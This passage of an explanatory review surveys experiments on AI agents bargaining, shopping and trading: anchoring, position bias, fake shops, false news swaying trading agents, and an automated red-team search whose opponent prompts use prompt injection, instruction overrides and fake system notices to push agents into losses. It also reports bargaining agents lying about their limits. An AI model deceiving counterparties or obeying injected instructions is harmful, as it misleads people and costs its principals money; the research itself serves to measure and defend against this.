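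Real agents' opening offers are surely less neat than this, but the arithmetic gives the right direction whenever only one side is informed. Neither side has to persuade the other. When two agents tend to meet in the middle, the one that starts further out gets the better deal, and an agent that doesn't know the other's limit starts further out. The informed side still got between 28% and 42% of the surplus on average, so its poor bargaining reduced its gain but didn't cause a loss.

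Dishonesty did little to help the informed agents, who ended up with the smaller share even though they misled opponents who were somewhat inclined to believe them. GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and scored honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie about one's limit, 1 is a misleading but technically true claim, and 2 is keeping quiet about anything that would hurt one's own case. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. On a matching scale for credulity, where 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them, uninformed agents averaged between 2.3 and 2.7. When neither side knew the other's limit, the Claude and GPT agents were more sceptical, with credulity scores between 1.4 and 1.9. GPT-5.2 was the only judge, and it was also one of the five models bargaining.

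In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could accept $1.32 for a loaf of bread told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30, and the buyer agreed to that price. The buyer could have paid up to $2.64, so the deal still left it 34 cents better off, though that was only about a quarter of the surplus.

Buyers lost money on average only against a seller that Miceli-Barone and colleagues had trained to maximise its profit. That seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's reservation price. The buyers ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its reasoning switched off. Under the halfway rule, the price can never exceed the buyer's own bid, so some of these buyers must have bid more than the goods were worth to them. Capping each bid at the buyer's reservation price would have prevented the losses.

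### When the opening price outweighs what the agents want

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents running Qwen3-235B bargain over ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery time, model, interior and warranty. Random weights determined how much each agent cared about each term, so price mattered a lot to some buyers and little to others. A buyer that cares little about price should be willing to pay more for, say, a better warranty, so the final price should depend on the weights.

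In 123 deals for sedans, the final price was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price, but it closely followed the first price either agent proposed.

The agents did not turn knowledge of each other's priorities into better deals. In some negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other's priorities. The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood it, and informed buyers identified the seller's priorities with over 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation. On a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the best possible contract, sellers averaged 0.45 when neither side had a list and 0.40 when only the seller had one, while their buyers' average rose from 0.65 to 0.72. Sellers used the list mostly to accommodate the buyer, and they didn't get a noticeably higher price when they gave up the model or interior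 they preferred.

Requiring each agent to name a concession and a matching demand before every offer didn't solve this. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient.

This experiment could not test whether agents would agree to loss-making deals, because the rules allowed only deals that were better for both sides than their walk-away points. Each agent's walk-away point was the worst contract within its permitted ranges. An agent could still get a poor share.

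The correlation between opening and final prices is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks, because the agents chose their own opening prices. Anything that affects both prices will make them move together, even if the opening price does not influence the final one.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tests nine models in a simulated supply chain, where this problem shows up clearly. A retailer negotiates with a manufacturer over how many units to buy and the total price. Each unit costs the manufacturer $30 to make and sells for $60 in the shop. Only the retailer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40).

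When the retailer made the first offer, the correlation between the opening quantity and the final one was 0.91. This overstates the anchoring effect, because retailers that expected high demand both started and ended with larger orders. Among retailers with the same demand, the correlation was only 0.35 for high demand and 0.31 for low demand. The correlation for the total payment fell less, from 0.86 to 0.69 and 0.63, so anchoring could explain more of it. In the car experiment, the weak link between price and preferences rules out preferences as a common cause, but there could be others, such as which side happened to name a price first.

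### Bargaining with and without words

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested how much words matter in a negotiation by comparing house sales negotiated with and without them. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, whether they could talk or only exchange numbers. Of the four small OpenAI models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000 in both formats, which left the seller with none of the surplus. The other two models also reached almost the same price with words as without them.

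Background text had a larger effect. In further negotiations, Shah and colleagues varied each side's alternatives and time pressure, and ran every case with and without a description of the house and nearby properties. When the seller had good alternatives and plenty of time, GPT-4.1-mini typically settled at $232,500 with the description and $225,000 without it. When the buyer had those advantages instead, GPT-o4-mini's price was $225,000 without the description and $235,000 with it, so adding the description raised the price across the entire bargaining range despite the buyer's stronger position. Details of comparable houses are information as well as framing, but the agents already knew their own limits. Prices stayed within those limits, so the description shifted surplus between the sides without causing a loss.

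Liang and Xu ran a larger test of their own, repeating 2,160 supply-chain negotiations with all messages removed, so that the agents could only make, accept or reject offers. The buyer's average share of the surplus barely changed, from 53.5% with messages to 54.8% without.

This average understates the effect of messages because some models shifted in opposite directions. Without messages, the buyer's share rose from 40% to 64% for GPT-4o-mini and from 42% to 51% for GPT-5-mini, but fell from 51% to 46% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 54% to 50% for Gemini-3-Pro. The other five models, including GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, showed no detectable change.

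Even the figures for single models may understate the effect. Each model played both sides, so removing the messages affected both the buyer and the seller. If a model's messages are equally effective in both roles, the two effects cancel out. The test also can't separate framing from the messages' other content, such as claims about costs and threats to walk away.

### Which models make loss-making deals

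Shah and colleagues tested only small models from 2024 and 2025 and concluded that better models do not negotiate better. Liang and Xu covered a wider range, from GPT-4o-mini to flagships such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro. They instructed each agent not to accept a contract with a negative profit, but 19.2% of deals in the weakest of three model tiers still left one side with a loss, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and 0.0% among the flagships.

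| Model | Tier | Loss-making deals | Buyer's share of the surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Baseline | 36.2% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Baseline | 20.0% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Baseline | 2.9% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | Middle | 1.7% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | Middle | 0.0% | 42% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Middle | 0.0% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | Flagship | 0.0% | 38% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Flagship | 0.0% | 54% |
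| Qwen3-Max | Flagship | 0.0% | 91% |

Almost all the losses came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that don't reason before they answer. They are also the oldest, so it's hard to tell whether reasoning or general progress made the difference. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which does reason, had a far lower rate than the other two models in its tier.

The losses look more like bad arithmetic than persuasion by an opponent. One buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units that it could expect to resell for about $2,161, and described this in its private reasoning as a small profit. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350. In both cases the agent proposed the loss-making terms itself.

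Buyers lost money in 5.1% of deals and sellers in 1.4%. A seller only has to multiply the quantity by the unit cost, but a buyer must estimate how many units it will sell. The difference suggests that agents are most at risk when the value of a deal is hard to calculate.

The flagship models rarely made loss-making deals, but this doesn't prove that they are safe. They made none in 720 negotiations against copies of themselves, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. In 1,440 negotiations between flagships from different companies, they made three, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. None of their opponents had searched for a damaging wording, so these rates are closer to the average across wordings than to the rate for the most damaging one.

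Avoiding losses also did not guarantee a good share of the surplus. Qwen3-Max sellers signed almost no loss-making contracts, but when the model played both sides, the seller made an average profit of $131 and the buyer made $1,405. Against the other two flagship models, Qwen3-Max sellers kept an average of 27% of the surplus, and only 21% when the buyer was Gemini-3-Pro. A firm that checked its seller only for loss-making contracts would have missed these low shares.

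## Listings and market messages written for AI buyers and traders

Sellers can't answer an AI shopper's objections in a product listing, as they could in a negotiation. But one listing reaches every agent that visits the page, and sellers can use sales figures to check whether a new version works better. People who post market news online can reach trading agents in a similar way, because these agents may read the posts alongside price data.

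A seller can frame its product, which means describing it differently while staying truthful, or it can lie about the product, itself or its competitors. Much of the evidence on listings, and nearly all of the evidence on market news, comes from experiments that tested lies.

### Rewriting a true description

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured what a seller gains from rewriting a product listing honestly. They built a mock online shop called ACES and tested AI shoppers in it, running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each shopper saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings, and had to buy the one that would best suit a typical person. The experiment covered eight product categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines.

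Allouah and colleagues first had each model make 200 purchases in each category, with the products in random positions, to measure each product's normal share of sales. They then picked one product at random from those that had sold at all. A second AI model, acting for that product's seller, received the screenshot, the product's features and its competitors' market shares. It rewrote the description to appeal to the AI shopper, with instructions not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 purchases with the same sequence of positions, so that only the description had changed.

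The rewrite raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. About nine-tenths of the total gain came from six of the 24 combinations of category and model, where the share rose by between 9 and 24 points. Only these six increases were statistically significant, but chance alone would produce only about one significant result in 24.

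Each result came from a single attempt. A seller could request a hundred rewrites, test them all on a copy of the shopper and publish the best, which should gain it considerably more. A follow-up experiment with coffee beans automates this kind of search. Competitors can run the same search, though, and Allouah and colleagues did not test what happens when several sellers rewrite their descriptions at once.

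Some of the gain may come from new information rather than framing. The seller's model had a list of the product's features, so it could mention true ones that the old description left out. For example, an AI shopper might switch to a mousepad because the new description mentions its non-slip base.

The experiment also can't show that the shoppers' principals lost anything. The eight products differed in many ways and none was the correct choice, so a higher share for one seller might be good or bad for buyers. The shoppers also had to buy something, so their purchases can't be compared with buying nothing.

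### Order on the page and order of arrival

A product's position on the page is a purer case of framing, because moving a product tells the shopper nothing about it unless the marketplace ranks by quality. Allouah and colleagues tested position in a separate experiment with 500 random page layouts per category. They also varied prices, ratings and review counts, and added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability that a shopper picks product j is

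P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where Uⱼ is the product's appeal and the sum runs over all eight products. Position, tags, price, rating and reviews each add to or subtract from a product's appeal. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.22, which multiplies the odds of a sale by about 3.4.

All three models favored the top row, but they favored different columns. GPT-4.1 favored the far left, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If all eight products were identical, each position would get 12.5% of the sales without position bias. With Claude Sonnet 4, the bottom right corner would get 4.5%, and the two middle positions in the top row about five times as much each.

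Allouah and colleagues converted these effects into money by calculating how much a seller could raise its price without losing sales:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | about 33% | 67% | about 25% |
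| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The largest figures are rough because the experiment changed prices only modestly, and a doubling in price is probably outside the range it tested. They still suggest that a place in the top row can help a seller more than a better rating. The marketplace assigns that place, so it has some of the same influence over an agent that a counterparty has through its wording.

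The "Overall Pick" tag is different because it is a claim that the marketplace picked the product. An AI shopper may be right to trust the tag if the marketplace chooses its picks honestly.

A "Sponsored" tag made the models slightly less likely to choose a product, cutting its chance of a sale from 10% to between 8% and 9%. But advertisers usually get a better position in return. With Claude Sonnet 4, an advertisement that moved a product from the bottom row to the top would roughly triple its estimated odds of a sale, despite the tag. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gain from the better position and the loss from the tag would nearly cancel out.

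Telling the shoppers to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. Also telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", but some position bias remained. The bias also persisted when the shoppers received the products as a plain list of data without images, so the screenshot wasn't the cause. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row, but the official release favored the top, so a seller relying on tests of the preview version would have aimed for the wrong row after the update.

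The MIT Media Lab ran a broader test of 17 agents in more than 80,000 shopping experiments. Product order, ratings, prices and psychological nudges largely determined what the agents bought, and the agents tended to follow simple, brittle rules.

The order in which offers arrive may matter even more than the order on a page. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which AI assistants shop for customers and other agents represent restaurants or contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with some of them, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer benefits only if the purchase includes every item and amenity requested:

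customer's surplus = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer orders dishes that cost $20 on average and wants outdoor seating. Paying $18 at a restaurant with outdoor seating gives the customer a surplus of $22. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer loses the full $18.

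Depending on the model and the market, the assistants picked the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely picked the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate. When choosing a contractor, it took the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13%.

By contrast, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little preference for any position in search results that listed three identical businesses. GPT-4.1 had a strong position bias in ACES, so the bias seems to depend on the task. Choosing which of three businesses to contact is easier than picking one product from eight in a single step.

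Accepting the first offer hurts the customer only when a worse business answers faster, and there are signs that this happened. When the assistants saw 100 restaurants in their search results instead of three, the customers' total surplus fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists brought in more early proposals from unsuitable businesses, which the assistants then accepted. Longer lists may also have confused the models, since most of them contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. If the first explanation is right, a seller can get an agent to accept a poor deal by replying quickly.

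### Details that agents overlook

A truthful listing can also make important details easy to miss. In the simplest ACES test, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest product about 9% of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed a 1% discount more than 63% of the time. These mistakes cost little, and they became rarer as the price gap grew.

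Larger mistakes are possible when an agent has to look for the details. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested this with eight models that chose between packs of coffee, as Nordqvist (2026) describes in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*. The agents had to request each piece of information separately, including the weight of the pack, which they needed to work out the price per unit. In some sessions each request was free, and in others it carried a simulated cost of $10. The agents' instructions either asked for the lowest price per weight or set a vaguer goal. The table gives the share of sessions in which they chose the coffee with the lowest unit price:

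| Goal | Free requests | $10 per request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and requests were costly, the agents often didn't check the weight or the cents in the price. Splitting a price into dollars and cents is artificial, but agents could still skip the weight when Wadi and Ma put the price in a single field.

The fall from 89% to 29% may be partly reasonable. If each request really cost $10, finding the weight of a pack of coffee would usually cost more than it saved. The experiment shows that agents stop looking for information when it is expensive to get, not that listings fool them. Sellers could still exploit this by making a detail slow or awkward to retrieve, because the agent may then buy without it.

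The principal can limit the damage by giving the agent a specific goal, which reduced the drop from 60 percentage points to 11. A buyer who asks for the lowest price per kilogram, rather than for "good coffee", tells the agent to check the weight instead of leaving it to decide which details are worth checking.

### False claims in listings

In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues also compared honest business descriptions with ones that contained invented credentials, invented reviews and popularity, or false warnings about competitors. Two further versions used prompt injection, either a direct order to choose the business or made-up emergencies at its rivals. The researchers then counted payments to the manipulating business, with a maximum of three.

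Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected by all five. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, and the dishonest business usually averaged less than one payment. The exception was the stronger injection in the restaurant market, where it averaged 1.6 payments with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. False credentials and invented popularity also won that business extra payments, especially from the two small models. A third open model, Qwen3-14B, completed so few purchases that its results provide little evidence about manipulation.

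These results provide little evidence about framing, because every dishonest description added false information. A restaurant would have good reason to mention an award it had really won, and an assistant to consider it. To isolate the effect of wording, an experiment would have to describe the same real award in several ways.

The payment counts also don't measure how much customers lost. A restaurant that invents an award may still serve the right dishes at a fair price, in which case it takes business from a competitor without harming the customer.

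Fake shops are a clearer threat to the customer's money. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Some of these sites impersonated real retailers, and others sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned the shopper away.

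CBS News reported in *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) that scammers now use AI to create fake online shops. This presumably makes the shops cheaper to produce. The chatbots in Podqi's test only gave advice. An agent that acted on the same advice could lose the whole purchase price, even if it judged the listing's wording well, because a fake shop may never deliver the goods.

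### News and posts that move trading agents

When a stock-trading agent acts on a false post, the person who wrote the post is usually not the counterparty. The agent's order goes to an exchange and fills at roughly the market price, so the post can change what the agent does without transferring any of its principal's money to the writer. In the lamp shop, by contrast, the shop loses every dollar that the buyer negotiates off the price.

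Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, measured how easily false posts change an agent's decisions. Their main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. It received price data, technical indicators and news about one of 15 US stocks, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold. They added one manipulated item to the news and checked whether the agent's order changed. Without a manipulated item, the order never changed in 150 repeated runs.

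False market information changed the agent's order in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for prompt injection. Two fabricated reports of about 30 words each, one about an arrest and one about a resignation, changed it every time for all 15 stocks. False information worked more often because the agent's job was to act on news, and it could act on false news without breaking its instructions. The injected instructions to abandon its trading policy conflicted with that job.

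Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. With five of the strongest manipulations, GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of trials, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. But when false items appeared as ordinary headlines, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed its decision 72% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 70%, compared with 60% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision 46% of the time when it saw false items as ordinary headlines, but ignored the same items when a label marked them as adversarial. A test with labelled items can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. The difference is not evidence that the model is irrationally sensitive to framing, because an agent ought to trust an item less if it is labelled as adversarial.

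Wang and Saxena also varied the presentation while keeping the central claim the same. Removing the source or the signs of urgency from the fabricated arrest report reduced its success from 100% to 0%. Calling the claim unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%. At first sight, this appears to be very strong sensitivity to framing.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, this part of the study tested each report on only one stock, with five runs per version, and the model was set to answer almost identically each time. Second, a source or a date is itself a claim, and a report that cites investigators is better evidence than one that cites nobody, if the citation is genuine. The agent's mistake was to give the citation so much weight when anyone can type an investigator's title.

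*Market Signal Injection* (2026) offers a cleaner test because it changed only how the information was presented. AI agents that set prices received the same market figures in different number formats, or with the competing firms in a different order. Giving prices in cents or listing the agent's own firm last detectably changed the agents' results, but writing the numbers as words or reversing the order of the firms did not. Each condition had only five runs, so small effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

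### Profit and loss

Whether false posts cost trading agents money is much less clear than whether they change decisions. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, giving the agent $10,000 and letting it borrow another $10,000. A single false post made little difference and left the agent slightly better off on average, by $30 if the post was optimistic and $125 if it was pessimistic. Repeated posts had larger effects on the final value of the account:

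| Stock | Repeated optimistic posts | Repeated pessimistic posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

Most of these stocks rose during the two months, so agents usually made money when false posts led them to buy. Much of the average gain came from Micron, and without it the average was $590. In a falling market, these purchases would probably have lost money.

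The optimistic posts still exposed the principal to risks it hadn't chosen, increasing the account's largest fall from its peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points. An agent can profit by luck after a false report, so changed decisions and added risk are better measures of its weakness than two months of profit.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) found that false news lowered trading agents' returns, though the agents still made a profit. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US stocks on a replay of October's prices, with no trading fees. An agent that could choose its own tools returned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news, and 5.3% when fabricated stories replaced the genuine ones. The fabricated stories cost it about $317 compared with genuine news and $128 compared with no news.

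A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, returned 5.8% when exposed to fabricated news and had far smaller swings than the first. It kept only 27% of its money invested on average, against the first agent's 69%, so it had less to lose from a bad decision. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to these structural limits, not to any skill at recognizing false stories.

Another reported loss comes from tampering that a human reader wouldn't see. Rizvani and colleagues, whose work Wang and Saxena summarize, put lookalike characters and hidden clauses into one day of headlines, which in the worst case cut a trading system's annual return by 17.7 percentage points. This is evidence that text can damage a trading system, but such tampering is very different from an honest change of wording.

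The evidence on trading losses is limited. One replay covers one month and the other covers two, and both depend on fabricated news. Neither tests whether rewording a true report or a true description of an asset can make an agent lose money.

The writer's profit is even harder to estimate. To gain from a false post, the writer has to trade too, for example by buying a stock before the post leads agents to buy it and then selling at the higher price. Wang and Saxena estimate that this might earn about $10 per agent in a thinly traded stock, and less in the large companies they tested. At $10 per agent, a post read by 10,000 agents would earn the writer about $100,000.

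## Automated search for wording that makes an agent accept a loss

Few counterparties in the bargaining and shopping experiments looked for the messages that would harm an agent most. The seller that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to maximize its profit was an exception. In 2026, two research groups automated the search for such messages. One group repeatedly rewrote an opponent's instructions, keeping the versions that earned the most from a particular agent. The other had a language model invent about 30,000 tactics and measured how often they made a seller lose money.

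### Keeping whatever earns the most

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play simple economic games against an opponent whose instructions changed during the search. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The opponent always ran on GPT-5.2, whichever model the target agent used. Each side began with a similar short prompt that gave the rules, its role and its private reservation price, and told it to maximize its own payoff.

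In each round, the search generates three variants of every opponent prompt in its current pool. Each variant plays a batch of games against the target, and its score is its average profit. The four most profitable variants become the next pool, and after five rounds the best one becomes the finished opponent. A round therefore tests at most 12 variants, and the whole search tests at most 60. Even at 20 games per variant, that is only 1,200 games.

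The search uses only profit as feedback. Nobody reads the messages or labels them as deceptive, so the search keeps any wording that makes money, whether through a good argument, a lie or a planted instruction.

The best of the 60 candidates probably owed part of its score to luck, so Wang and colleagues tested it in 20 new games against the same target. The original opponent also played 20 games for comparison.

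The search produces instructions for an opponent rather than a fixed text that a buyer could paste into an offer. The opponent writes new messages in every game and can react to the target's replies.

### Splitting 100 points

In the ultimatum game, the two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to split 100 points. (In the textbook version, one player makes a single offer, but here both can make proposals.) Each player has a reservation value of 30, and both get a surplus of zero if they don't agree.

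A player's surplus is its share minus 30. Since the shares add up to 100, the two surpluses in any deal add up to 100 − 60 = 40. If the opponent's surplus is 50, the target's must be −10. An opponent can earn a surplus above 40 only if the target accepts a share below 30, a loss it could have avoided by refusing.

| Target | Opponent's average surplus before the search | Opponent's average surplus after the search | Target's average surplus after the search |
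| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

Before the search, the opponent got about half of the surplus from every model. Afterwards, it took 95 of the 100 points from GPT-OSS-120B in all 20 games. The model accepted the remaining five points, although its prompt set its reservation value at 30.

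GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points in a typical deal, although its opponent's average of just under 40 makes it look like the only model that avoided losses. That average includes games without a deal, in which the opponent earned nothing. GPT-5.2's own average was −13.1, so the two sides together averaged 26 points per game. Every deal adds exactly 40 points to the combined total, so about 65% of the games, or 13 out of 20, ended in a deal. In those 13 games the opponent's average surplus was about 60, so the typical split was around 90 to 10.

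At least nine of the 13 deals must have been losses, because the opponent can't earn more than 70 in any one game. The spread of the results suggests that all 13 were losses, since it closely matches what 13 deals near 60 and seven failures would produce.

For the other five models, the two averages add up to 40, so every game ended in a deal. One of the five, Kimi-K2, lost only 2.4 points per game, whereas GPT-5.2 refused a deal about a third of the time and made very bad deals otherwise. GPT-5.2 was the most robust of the six as measured by the opponent's profit, but Kimi-K2 did much better on the target's loss, which is what a principal cares about.

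Each of the paper's 95% intervals is centered on the opponent's surplus after the search, although the paper labels them as intervals for the increase in that surplus. GPT-5.2's interval runs from 25.3 to 52.9, with a midpoint of 39.1, while the increase was 18.85. The increases are unlikely to be due to chance, as the largest of the six p-values is 0.006.

### Renting out a chip below cost

The trade game is closer to the lamp sale. The target rents out an H100, an Nvidia chip for running AI, for 24 hours. The rental costs the target $40, and the opponent values it at $80. Here too, a deal creates a total surplus of $40, so an opponent that earns more than $40 has paid less than the target's cost.

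The results vary too little for any of the games after the search to have ended without a deal. The average price was therefore $80 minus the opponent's average surplus:

| Target | Opponent's surplus before the search | Opponent's surplus after the search | Average price after the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $29.10 | $60.26 | $19.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | $25.65 | $48.75 | $31.25 |
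| MiniMax-M2.5 | $24.55 | $48.50 | $31.50 |
| GLM-4.6 | $24.80 | $45.25 | $34.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | $19.68 | $40.50 | $39.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | $17.85 | $36.75 | $43.25 |

Five of the six sellers lost money on average, though Kimi-K2 lost only 50 cents. The sixth, GPT-5.2, made an average profit of $3.25. Its prices had a standard deviation of about $5, so it probably made a few sales below $40 as well.

GPT-OSS-120B also did worst in a game about funding a public project. The project is worth 70 to each player and goes ahead if their contributions reach 100. After the search, the opponent earned the full 70 in every game, so it contributed nothing and GPT-OSS-120B paid 100 for a project worth 70 to it.

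Wang and colleagues also tested a sealed-bid auction in which the players could chat before bidding on an item worth 30 to each. A losing bidder pays nothing, so a target that bids too low misses a bargain but doesn't lose money. The opponent's average surplus against Kimi-K2 rose from 4.45 to 27.35, so it won the item for less than 3 on average.

### Greed, lies and wording

These experiments show that a counterparty can get an AI agent to accept a loss, but they don't show that wording alone is enough. The search rewrote the opponent's whole approach, including how much it asked for. The original opponent usually settled for something like an even split and may never have asked for 95 points. To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the larger demands, Wang and colleagues would have needed another opponent that made the same extreme offers in plain words.

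There is some indirect evidence that simply making greedy offers would have failed. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open models, including GPT-OSS-120B, in negotiations on behalf of a person, such as refund disputes and sales of used goods. The counterparty followed a fixed formula for its concessions and used prewritten messages. Its opening offers were so bad for the person that a simple program that always accepted the first offer broke the person's limit in 99% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B broke it in only 3%, even at low reasoning effort. The same model accepted a loss in all 20 ultimatum games against the finished opponent. The tasks are different, but the model evidently doesn't accept every bad offer.

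Liu also tested changing the counterparty's language while keeping its concession formula the same. Across all 17 models, false urgency raised the share of negotiations with a breach of duty by one percentage point, and an invented legal or policy limit didn't raise it at all. Breaches here include leaking private information and exceeding the agent's authority, as well as accepting a deal below the agent's limit. Both tactics also appear among those that the profit search kept, so a type of tactic can have almost no effect in its standard form and still have versions that do serious damage.

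Many of the finished opponents' messages also misstated the game's terms without changing them. Some misdescribed how shares convert into payoffs, and others invented limits on what the target could bid. These messages show how much a counterparty can gain by controlling what an agent reads, which is a broader power than choosing between true descriptions.

### How much of it was prompt injection

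Wang and colleagues conclude that their opponents relied mainly on negotiating tactics such as urgency, made-up procedures and plausible-sounding constraints, rather than on prompt injection. The paper's appendix makes this harder to accept. It sorts the opponents' messages from the four games into 21 clusters, four of which have prompt injection or instruction hijacking in their names. In three more clusters, the sample message orders the target to disregard its other instructions, and two others involve fake system notices. Every game has at least one such cluster, and one of the four examples that the main text presents as representative is labelled as prompt injection.

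The conclusion could still be right. The number of clusters doesn't show how many messages each contains, and several clusters are ordinary bargaining: proposing an even split, trading small concessions, or asking for the seller's lowest price. Even a count of messages wouldn't settle the question, because injection could appear in a tenth of them and still be the main reason the search was profitable, if it caused most of the losses. Settling it would require knowing the profit from each type of message. The clusters also combine messages written for all six targets, so they don't show what worked on GPT-5.2 in particular.

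The samples from the trade game suggest that injection produces the worst prices. The bids that came with injected orders or fake compliance notices are $12 and $18, while those that came with ordinary haggling or pressure range from $20 to $55. This is weak evidence, because the bids are single examples of what the opponent offered, not prices that a target accepted. In Liu's experiment, too, injected instructions had by far the largest effect of the language-only tactics, raising the breach rate by 16 points.

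A future search could forbid injection. *AgentPhishing* (2026) does this for deceptive emails, refining them against an agent's behavior but excluding instruction overrides and fabricated system directives. The same restriction in the ultimatum game would show how many of its 65 points the opponent would still get if it could only persuade, bluff and lie. Banning false claims as well would come close to measuring the value of framing alone.

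### Warning rules from lost games

Wang and colleagues then used the records of the most damaging games to protect the targets. They selected ultimatum, trade and public-project games in which the target had made a loss, and auction games in which the opponent's surplus was at least 25. The target model read these records, identified its recurring mistakes and wrote a short list of general warnings. The researchers put this list at the start of the model's prompt, changed nothing else, and had it play the same opponent again.

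The warnings ended the average losses in the ultimatum game for all six models. GPT-5.2's average surplus rose from −13.1 to 9.3, GPT-OSS-120B's from −25 to 7, and MiniMax-M2.5's from −17.85 to 1.55. Average surplus also became positive in the trade and public-project games. In the auction, the opponent no longer reached a surplus of 25 in any game.

Much of this gain comes from avoiding losses. An agent that refused every offer would earn zero, so MiniMax-M2.5's 1.55 is barely better than never making a deal. An even split would have earned it 20. The averages don't show whether the warned targets refused most offers or accepted most of them for a small profit. The difference matters to a shop because turning away ordinary customers also costs it money.

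The intervals around the gains are also too narrow. GLM-4.6's average loss without the warnings is uncertain by more than four points in either direction, but the interval for its improvement extends less than one point either way. The gains of 8 to 32 points are large enough that correcting this error would not eliminate them.

A greater limitation is that the main test used the same opponent that had produced the warnings. A real counterparty whose tactics stopped working would run the search again, and another 60 candidates wouldn't cost much. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the warned targets hold up against a new search in most settings but need further rounds of attack and correction in a minority, though they give no figures. Until someone measures this, the positive averages are best read as evidence of protection against known tactics.

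### Thirty thousand tactics from Wikipedia

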